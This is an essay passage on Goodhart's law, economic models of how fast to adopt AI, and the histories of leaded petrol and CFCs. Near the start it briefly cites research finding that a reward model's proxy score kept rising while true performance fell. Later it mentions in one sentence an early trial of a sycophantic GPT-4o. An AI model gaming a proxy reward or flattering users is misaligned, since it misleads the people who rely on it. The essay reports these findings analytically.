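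Testing pupils without AI would help, but only if officials compared the scores with the right baseline. With six hours of AI help, pupils still score nine points more than they did before they had any. An official who compared those two scores would report a benefit, although the last two hours had done harm. That comparison shows no loss until pupils get more than eight hours.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle that maximising a measure may not maximise a goal, even if the two are positively correlated under one set of conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a proxy score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell.

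The trouble with the argument is that it doesn't apply to every measure. Let M be the measure and G the goal, and consider the average of G among cases where M exceeds some level m:

E[G | M > m].

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines how this average changes as m rises. In the benign case, G approaches its maximum. In the weak case, G stays below some limit short of the maximum, so ever higher scores can't produce the best outcome. In the strong case, G falls towards its minimum, and pursuing the measure destroys what people wanted.

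Whether pursuing a measure stays useful depends largely on how often the measure is extremely wrong. If homework marks were always within five points of a pupil's real ability, a mark of 95 would guarantee an ability of at least 90, and aiming for high marks would remain sensible. But if some pupils could get full marks by having an AI do all their work, the highest marks would increasingly go to those pupils. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a mathematical result along these lines. Pursuing a measure stays useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as extreme errors become relatively more common.

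So a measure won't necessarily fail just because people are pursuing it. But success in a trial doesn't show that it will keep working, because extreme errors are rare in ordinary conditions and the trial may contain none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends checking a measure under the pressures it will actually face. This would be easy in the school example, since an annual test without AI would reveal the decline as soon as it began. Checking is much harder for things that society values but rarely measures, such as friendship or independence of mind, and the over-optimisation argument is most convincing for these.

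Regulation can fail in a similar way. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms learn to satisfy formal rules while the harm moves to places regulators don't monitor, so compliance can rise without anyone being safer. The white paper's argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often this happens.

### Confidence from quiet years

Healthy indicators and years without a disaster can also make people overconfident. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the first ten years will look the same whether or not it is coming. Ten years without harm are still good evidence against harms that would have appeared within five. People may not make this distinction, because by then the technology is familiar, earlier warnings seem not to have come true, and anyone who repeats them starts to look like an alarmist.

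This confidence does damage if it leads a developer to speed up the rollout. Suppose a developer plans to reach everyone over twenty years, and the technology has a harm that takes eight years to trace and two to remedy. At the planned pace, half of all people are exposed by the time the correction arrives. But after five years, with a quarter of people exposed and no harm found, the developer decides that the technology is safe and doubles the pace, although this harm could not have shown up yet. By year ten, 75 per cent are exposed. A regulator might make a related mistake and stop paying for a long-term study because it had found nothing so far, which would also make the harm take longer to detect.

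Still, good experience justifies some confidence, since there would be little point in deploying gradually if it never allowed a developer to move faster. A developer could avoid the worst of the problem by writing down, before release, which harms should have appeared after one year, five years and ten. Five years without visible harm would then be a reason to worry less only about the harms expected by that point.

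## Whether knowledge comes from use or from the passage of time

People will learn very little from five years without incident among a few hundred users if knowledge of a harm comes mainly from use, but five years may be enough if it comes mainly from the passage of time. Economists have modelled both cases, and much of their disagreement about how fast society should adopt AI comes from which one they assume.

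### What it is worth to decide later

The earliest of these models dealt with wild land, where development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such an activity to some extent. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

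Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. There are two periods, and a planner finds out at the start of the second what the land is worth in each use. A planner who has waited can act on this news, while one who has already developed the land can't. The value of keeping the choice open is called the option value:

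E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and of preserving the land, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The left-hand term is the average result if the planner learns the benefits before choosing the better use. The right-hand term is the result if the planner must choose using only the average benefits. The difference is never negative, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, including himself, had used only the right-hand term.

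The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose full adoption of a system brings society a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if the system is harmless, and a loss of 3 in each period if it is harmful. The system has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless, so the average result, without discounting, is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period.

Adopting the system now, irreversibly, is worth 0.4. Waiting yields nothing in the first period. If society learns from the passage of time whether the system is harmful, it then adopts the system only if it is harmless, and waiting is worth 0.8. If society learns nothing, it faces the same odds one period later, and waiting is worth 0.2. The option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 0.6.

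A trial with 10 per cent of people brings a gain of 0.02 in the first period. If it reveals whether the system is harmful, society gains 0.8 from adopting a harmless system but loses 0.06 on average because it can't withdraw a harmful one from the people in the trial, for a total of 0.76. If the result comes after the second period has begun, the trial is worth only 0.22.

| Choice in the first period | Truth known by the second period | Truth comes later |
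|---|---|---|
| Wait (time reveals the truth) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Irreversible trial with 10 per cent | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Full irreversible adoption | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full reversible adoption | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the right-hand column, where the truth comes too late, waiting and running a trial are the worst choices in the table, which weakens the critics' case against gradual deployment. The column also weakens the case for gradual deployment, because reversible adoption is worth no more than irreversible adoption when nobody knows that there is anything to reverse. Society has to rely on its initial estimate of the risk. If the chance of harm had been 30 per cent instead of 20, adopting the system would have lost an average of 0.2 per period, and the best choice would have been never to adopt it.

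Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn before it includes a value for waiting in a cost–benefit analysis. Fisher likewise stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns something in the meantime.

### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. Its model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Some of the sectors using it then can't switch back, and misuse does more damage the more capable the technology is.

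A planner acting for society should let sector i adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ_i − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gets immediately. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the chance that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the value of what a stuck sector loses, namely the old technology's future output and any damage (δ_i) in excess of what the new technology produces. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the two technologies' growth rates.

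Each year without a disaster lowers μ, and the new technology's lead over the old one keeps growing. Adoption therefore becomes worthwhile in one sector after another, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage. The best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly confident.

Adoption can be very slow. Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper gives an example with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. Under the paper's rule, no sector adopts the new technology for the first 18 years. The share of sectors using it then reaches 3 per cent by year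 20, 29 per cent by year 30 and 100 per cent by about year 40. The delay is partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so the first adopters would gain almost nothing.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because faster improvement also makes the damage from a disaster grow faster, and when the future is so valuable, a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. This result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) show in the *Online Appendix* that if the damage stays constant as the technology improves, faster growth speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The convex shape of the adoption path also depends on how sectors differ. When they differ in how much they would gain rather than in how much damage they would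 suffer, learning can make it better to start fast and then slow down.

In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, so even a gradual rollout can be much too fast for everyone else. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A regulator could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but would need very detailed knowledge to do so. A cruder option is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

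The most important assumption here is that society can learn about a technology's risks without using it. In the model, the disaster arrives at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. In the numerical example, the chance of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent during the 18 years without adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is reasonable for a security flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for the effect of ten years' daily use on a child, which nobody can discover while no child uses the product. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help society learn, and leave this to future research.

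### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning from the passage of time "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that a planner can discover a harm only by letting people use the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful and a share x of society uses it in the first period, the chance of finding out before the second period is x. Full adoption is certain to expose the harm, a trial with 10 per cent of society has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, and the planner learns nothing by waiting.

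If society can reverse its decision, the planner should either adopt fully or not at all. With the benefits and losses from the earlier example, and no prospect of learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. Under Gans's assumptions, that limit rises to 40 per cent. If the chance of harm is 35 per cent, for example, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.4 in the first period, but the planner learns whether the technology is harmful and can expect a gain of 0.65 in the second. The planner should therefore adopt the technology despite the expected loss in the first period.

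Irreversibility makes the planner more careful, but not by as much as Acemoglu and Lensman's model might suggest. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, adoption by a share x in the first period is worth

0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x²

over the two periods. The middle term grows with x because more use brings more benefit and a better chance of a warning. The last term is the cost of being stuck with whatever society has already adopted. The best choice is to start with two-thirds of society, which is worth about 0.47, compared with 0.4 for full adoption and 0.2 for waiting. Even a mild pessimist, who puts the chance of harm at 26 to 28 per cent, should start with somewhat less than half.

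A 10 per cent trial is worth only 0.27 under these assumptions. The trial in the earlier example had the same number of people and the same risk, but it was worth 0.76 because it was sure to reveal the truth, while this one will probably miss it. The case for starting small therefore depends on how much a small group reveals about a large one.

Gans thinks laboratory tests are weakest where AI interacts with human behaviour, because they show a product's direct effect but not how people and institutions adjust to it. His example is schools, where AI could at first make students harder to assess and so demotivate them, but might provide personalised teaching in the longer run. A regulator who saw only the early effect might hold back something useful. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools to argue the opposite, that it may be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary education even after it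 is clear that they harm learning. Both could easily be right, because wide use may be the only way to learn how AI affects schools, and by then schools may be unable to stop using it.

The weakness in Gans's argument for speed is the length of a period. In his model, the planner learns whether the technology is harmful at the end of the first period, if enough people have used it. If a harm takes ten years of personal use to develop, that period has to last at least ten years, however many people use the technology. Adoption also has to remain reversible after everybody has used the technology for ten years, which is hard to ensure when people have built their schools or workplaces around it. If adoption has become irreversible by then, Gans's irreversible case applies, whatever the original terms of the contract.

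### When it takes both

Some harms become visible only after many people have used a technology for a long time. Suppose one user in ten thousand develops a serious problem after five years. A trial that follows a hundred people for ten years will almost certainly miss it, and so will a release to a million people that lasts one year. If a million people used the technology for five years, about a hundred would develop the problem. Combining data from the trial and the one-year release wouldn't help, since there would almost certainly be no cases in either.

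In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose effects can be learned from using it at a larger scale, from the passage of time, or from the two combined. New information can also change the meaning of earlier results. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it may know more about the technology than the regulator does. The firm also cares less about the harm than society does, or captures more of the gains. In the model, nobody can scale the technology back, so the only protection against bad news is to have limited the scale before it arrives.

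They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology itself, given what it knows at that point, and forbids the firm to go further. The next cap rises after good news and may stay the same after bad news. In the example where only an irreversible 10 per cent trial can show whether the system is harmful, and does so in time, the cap would be 10 per cent in the first period. It would rise to 100 per cent in the second period if the system proved harmless and stay at 10 per cent if it didn't.

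Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, however the firm learns and whichever of the model's allowed preferences apply. A firm that pushes up to the cap each time produces what the regulator would have chosen. A firm that goes more slowly sees some risk that the regulator may have missed, and society benefits from its caution. No tax distorts that decision below the cap. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this cap is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep to later.

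This is a strong result about the form of a policy, but it doesn't determine the speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo say democratic deliberation should decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the regulator's information. A firm that expects to profit from a harmful product has little reason to slow down, and it may hide what it knows, as DuPont did with PFAS. It would then go as far as the cap allowed, and the regulator would set the next cap without the evidence it most needed.

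### Whether no news is good news

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's, society grows more confident when nothing goes wrong. How much more confident it should be depends on whether a harm would have shown up by now. If μ is the initial chance of harm and s is the chance that a harmful technology would already have revealed itself, the chance of harm after a clean record is

μ(1 − s) / [μ(1 − s) + 1 − μ].

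In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new technologies, 200 are harmful. If each harmful technology has a 90 per cent chance of showing harm within a year, 180 of them will show it in the first year. The other 20 remain among the 800 harmless ones, so a technology with a clean first year has a 2.4 per cent chance of being harmful. If the chance of showing harm within a year is only 5 per cent, 190 harmful technologies remain undetected, and a technology with the same clean record has a 19.2 per cent chance of being harmful.

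In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster per year if the technology is dangerous. It then takes about 45 years without a disaster to lower the risk that it is dangerous from 20 to 2.4 per cent. For harms with a long delay, the risk may fall even more slowly, because the model assumes the same chance of disaster every year. Ten years without a disaster would lower the risk to about 13 per cent in their model, but for a cancer that never appears within 20 years of exposure, it should stay at 20 per cent.

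Somebody also has to be looking for the harm. If a harm has a 90 per cent chance of occurring within the year but only a 10 per cent chance of being noticed if it does, s is 9 per cent, and a year in which nobody notices the harm lowers the risk only to 18.5 per cent. OpenAI's early trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o had this problem.

A year with no visible harm also changes the mixture of risks. Suppose a technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a quick harm, which would show within a year with 90 per cent probability, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a slow one, which would show within a year with 5 per cent probability. Assume that it can't cause both. If neither harm shows in the first year, the chance of the quick one falls to about 1 per cent, while the chance of the slow one rises slightly, to 10.5 per cent. The total risk has nearly halved, which justifies some extra confidence.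 But about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from the slow harm, and another year with no visible harm would hardly reduce it.

This distinction matters for Koh and Sanguanmoo's own assessment of the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They wrote in June 2026 that with hindsight it "seems premature", that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that scaling had taught people a great deal. Three years without significant harm would be good evidence against harms that usually show within months. But for a harm with a 5 per cent chance of showing each year, those three years would lower a 20 per cent risk only to 17.7 per cent.

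In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo warn about this kind of confidence. They look for the pattern of learning that would do society the most damage if a regulator relied on something like a simple tax on research. In the worst case, the firm learns nothing at first. After that, each step without a disaster makes it just optimistic enough to take another, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and think it is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme. They propose a hard limit that the firm can't cross however confident it becomes, and that the regulator moves only when its own beliefs change.

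### When the answer takes decades

Waiting can remain the better choice over a longer latency than one would infer from the two-period table. Suppose the benefits and losses in that example continue every year forever, and society discounts the future at 4 per cent a year. Irreversible adoption now brings an average of 0.2 a year. Waiting for a conclusive answer brings four times as much, 0.8 a year, but only once the answer arrives. Waiting is therefore better unless the answer takes more than about 35 years. The same limit applies to an irreversible 10 per cent trial, as long as the trial is sure to reveal the truth eventually.

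The case for rapid adoption as a way to learn is more fragile. It still holds if the technology remains reversible until the harm appears, because society can enjoy the benefits until then and withdraw the technology if necessary. If the harm takes 20 years to appear, then with the same numbers, full adoption beats the 10 per cent trial only if the chance that society could still withdraw the technology after 20 years of universal use is above roughly 54 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is that high should side with Gans on this. Otherwise they should prefer a small group and a long wait, provided that a small group is enough to reveal the harm. It might not be enough for a rare harm like the one-in-ten-thousand problem, in which case neither policy does well.

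Waiting can also help even if society learns nothing from it, because a dangerous technology may become safe over time, for instance if researchers find a technical fix or governments pass better laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their 2026 model to include this possibility, and assume that making the technology safe is harder once it has reached a large scale. A speed limit then gives society time to prepare a remedy as well as to discover the problem. Preparation can also reduce the need for knowledge. If social insurance and other protections cut the loss in the two-period example from 3 to 1, the gain from learning the truth under reversible adoption falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Gans makes the same point about learning by doing: the better society is at limiting harm, the less it needs to learn quickly.

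### What the models leave out

In these models, the technology is either harmful or harmless, and it usually stays that way while society learns. But AI developers keep replacing their chatbots, and evidence about one may be only moderately informative about its successors. This makes both waiting and wide use less valuable than they look in the calculations.

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also indifferent to risk, so a 1 per cent chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1 per cent. They acknowledge that a more cautious planner could change the trade-off considerably. So could information about how large the damage might be. They describe the uncertainty about their model's parameters as huge, and the 40 and 60 years in their example are only illustrations.

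Gans's model has a single planner, but countries and companies can learn from one another's mistakes. Each would rather let somebody else run the risky experiment, so together they may experiment too little. Ordinary users who are harmed in the first period may not be the ones who benefit from the lesson in the second, and adding up gains and losses across society hides this. Gans also sets aside the concern that AI will concentrate economic and political power, because he doubts that any learning from adoption would tell policymakers what to do about it.

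Perhaps the most optimistic assumption is that someone acts as soon as the truth is known. In the two-period example, reversible adoption is worth 1.0 because society abandons a harmful system at the start of the second period. If the people in charge learn that the system is harmful but keep using it, reversible adoption is worth 0.4, the same as if nobody had found out.

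## Leaded petrol and CFCs, and whether warnings were missing or ignored

The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped develop both leaded petrol and CFCs while working for General Motors. American health officials raised the dangers of leaded petrol in 1922, before it went on sale, but drivers in Algeria were still using it 99 years later. CFCs, whose uses included spray cans, were on sale for more than 40 years before anyone predicted that they would damage the ozone layer. Both products did damage that appeared late, which seems to support the critics of gradual deployment. But better science would have helped much more with CFCs than with lead, where the bigger problem was that people with power didn't want to investigate the danger.

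### Lead in the 1920s

Car engines of the time "knocked", meaning that some of the fuel ignited too early, which wasted power and damaged the engine. In 1921 Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented this. He had also shown that ethanol worked, according to Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), but ethanol was easy to distil from grain and General Motors couldn't patent it. The newsletter concludes that the company suppressed a safe alternative because it wouldn't make money. Profit was clearly part of the reason, but lead was also cheap to use, since a few grams treated a gallon, while ethanol had to make up a substantial share of the fuel.

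Sales of leaded petrol began in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. A few weeks earlier, the US Surgeon General had written to the industry to ask about the risk to the public, according to David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz's history *A "Gift of God"?* (1985). Midgley replied that the question had received serious thought but nobody had done any experiments.

In October 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Some of the men had hallucinated and become violent, and most of the 49 people in the unit died or fell seriously ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales.

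The deaths showed that the concentrated additive could kill workers, which the industry could treat as a problem of factory safety. They didn't show that small amounts of lead from exhausts would harm the public, as they later harmed millions of people. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought they would. In April 1925 he predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use, and many cars would depend on it, before the public and the government noticed. His prediction, which proved right, described both feedback latency and entrenchment. Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, also called the fuel a public health hazard, and Changing Lanes recounts how the industry dismissed her.

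After the conference, a committee of experts examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who had used the fuel for up to about two years. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. But because the study had been short, the committee warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and asked the government to keep studying the question as more people used the fuel.

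This was a reasonable plan for gradual deployment, but the government never carried out the studies. When the Public Health Service returned to the subject in the late 1950s, its advisers said they regretted this, and then accepted the industry's request to put more lead in petrol.

### Who did the research

For about four decades, most American research on the health effects of lead came from Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to Ethyl. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from companies that made and sold the additive. Kehoe's work helped make the factories safer. He also argued that lead occurs naturally in everybody, that the body gets rid of it, and that it harms nobody below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood.

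Kehoe said he would change his mind if critics could show him evidence of harm. Jerome Nriagu, an environmental chemist, later called this the "show me the data" paradigm. The demand would have been fair if someone independent had been collecting the data, but in practice it let leaded petrol spread for as long as nobody did the research.

Kehoe also lacked a good comparison group. The people he tested in rural Mexico had little contact with cars, but they ate and drank from lead-glazed pottery. The lead he found in them seemed to confirm that lead in the body was natural. His mistake shows how hard it can be to find unexposed people when a harmful substance has more than one source.

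The geochemist Clair Patterson had a better comparison, because he used the Earth's history to estimate how much lead people would carry naturally. While measuring tiny traces of lead to work out the age of the Earth, he had learned that lead pollution contaminated almost every sample he handled. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he calculated that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount. The levels Kehoe took to be normal were common only because almost everyone had been exposed.

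Patterson's paper established that people had absorbed a great deal of lead, but it couldn't show how much damage ordinary exposure did. To measure that damage, researchers had to compare people who had more lead in their bodies with people who had less.

### A study of children's teeth

A blood test mostly shows lead exposure from the past few weeks or months, so a seven-year-old could have an ordinary result despite heavy exposure at the age of two. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, solved this problem by measuring the lead in baby teeth, because their dentine stores it for years.

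For *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (1979), Needleman and colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 young pupils in two towns near Boston, none of whom had a known history of lead poisoning. They compared 58 children whose teeth had high lead levels with 100 whose levels were low. The average IQ was 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. The high-lead children also did worse on tests of attention and language, and none of the 39 other variables the researchers examined explained the differences. Teachers also rated the behaviour of 2,146 pupils and reported more problems at each higher level of lead.

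A parent or teacher would have been unlikely to notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points in one child. Across a population, though, if the average falls from 100 to 95.5 and the standard deviation stays at 15, the share of children with an IQ below 70 nearly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. In a class of 30, that is a rise from an average of 0.7 children to 1.3, which could easily be chance.

The study couldn't prove on its own that lead caused the harm, because the researchers hadn't assigned children to lead exposure at random. Two psychologists who had worked for the lead industry's side later accused Needleman of misconduct, but an inquiry at his university found mistakes and no misconduct. Stronger evidence came from *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005), which pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 other children over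 time. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only 1.9 more as it rose from 10 to 20, so the loss per microgram was greatest at levels far below Kehoe's threshold.

### How lead left petrol

The United States had begun to restrict lead before Needleman published, partly for an unrelated reason. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases, which carmakers planned to achieve with catalytic converters. Leaded petrol had become entrenched in older engines, but lead ruins the converters, so most new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol.

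The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973. Ethyl and other companies sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rules by five votes to four. The majority held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without proof that anyone had already been harmed. Under Kehoe's standard of evidence, the agency would probably have had to wait for that proof.

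Withdrawing the fuel then produced some of the best evidence against it. Annest and colleagues reported in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983) that average blood lead in Americans fell by 37 per cent over that period, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. This made it hard for the industry to keep arguing that petrol contributed little to the lead in people's bodies. By 1986 the EPA had cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol to about a tenth of its early-1980s level, and in 1996 the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. Average blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990.

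In this case people learned by using less of a technology, which economic models of adoption mostly leave out. They could do so because lead leaves the blood fairly quickly and a national survey happened to be taking blood samples at the time. Without the survey, the government would have made the same cut in petrol lead but learned much less from it.

Other countries took longer. Most poorer countries were still selling leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, though some small aircraft still use it.

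By then, lead had already done lasting harm. *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) combined blood surveys with records of leaded petrol use and estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. The estimated loss was about six points each for people born in the late 1960s. These figures depend on modelling, especially for people born before the surveys began, and blood tests also pick up lead from paint and pipes. The total could be well off, but the conclusion that lead did widespread harm would still hold.

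Treatment doesn't seem to reverse the harm to children exposed to lead. *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children Exposed to Lead* (Rogan et al., 2001) describes a trial in which 780 toddlers received either a drug that removes lead or a placebo. The drug lowered blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better than the placebo group on tests of thinking and behaviour, so a regulator who looked only at blood lead would have wrongly reported a recovery.

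### CFCs and a harm that nobody suspected

CFCs looked like a safety improvement. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that were poisonous, flammable or both, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable, and when Midgley presented one to fellow chemists in 1930, he breathed some in and used it to blow out a candle.

A careful regulator at the time would almost certainly have approved CFCs, since nobody was testing household products for their effect on the stratosphere. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also means they can drift around the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. In the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, as dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) explains.

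By the early 1970s James Lovelock had built an instrument sensitive enough to find CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases must end up, in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). The danger came from two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

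ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Molina and Rowland made this prediction before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society can discover a technology's risks without using more of it, and that is roughly what happened with CFCs. The discovery depended on advances in chemistry and would probably have come at about the same time if the world had used half as many spray cans. Slower growth in CFC use would then have meant less damage by the time of the warning.

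### From prediction to treaty

The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the risks to ozone in 1975 (WMO, 2025). The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could use a different gas or a pump, and no one had to replace appliances such as refrigerators.

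But other uses kept growing, and many countries did nothing. The case for action also seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. By 1984 it had lowered this to 2 to 4 per cent. Companies that wanted to wait for better evidence could point to the falling estimates.

Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica Reveal Seasonal ClOx/NOx Interaction* (1985) that average October ozone at one station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The models had not predicted this loss because they left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Satellites had recorded the low values too, but NASA's software flagged them as possible errors, and its scientists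 hadn't yet confirmed they were real.

The British team noticed the change because it had been taking the same measurement since the 1950s and had earlier readings to compare with the new ones. This kind of monitoring is cheap, but it is hard to defend in a budget because most years of measurements show nothing unusual.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole. An aircraft expedition was collecting the key evidence over Antarctica that month. The treaty initially aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but after the results came in, governments tightened it until it required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

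Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company had scaled back its search around 1980, when regulation began to look unlikely. So the lack of substitutes, which was used as an argument against stronger rules, was partly a result of weak regulation. It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes.

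The danger was even greater than negotiators knew. In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer If Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated CFC production growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone.

Some of the substitutes also caused a slow problem. HFCs don't damage ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the treaty in 2016 to cut them back. According to the WMO, 164 parties have ratified the amendment, which should avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

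### Damage that outlasts the ban

If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years in the atmosphere and nobody emits any more, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/τ).

CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years. Of the amount released, 61 per cent remains in the atmosphere after 50 years, 37 per cent after 100 years and 10 per cent after 230 years.

Delaying a ban can therefore delay recovery by much longer than the ban itself was delayed. Suppose the use of such a gas is growing fast enough to double the amount in the air every ten years. If governments ban it ten years later than they could have, the air contains twice as much on the day of the ban and takes 69 years to return to the level at which an earlier ban would have started. Counting the extra decade of use, recovery comes 79 years later. CFC growth was slower than this after 1974, so the actual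 setback was smaller, but the calculation shows why a few years of argument during rapid growth can matter so much.

The CFC case also shows why feedback is poor even after governments adopt a remedy. They adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica kept rising until around 2000. Those levels have since declined by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

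The size of the ozone hole in a single year reveals very little about progress, and someone with data only from 2025 and 2026 might have concluded that the treaty had failed. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that looks after the treaty, attributes the increase mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the ozone layer with NASA, quotes an estimate that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

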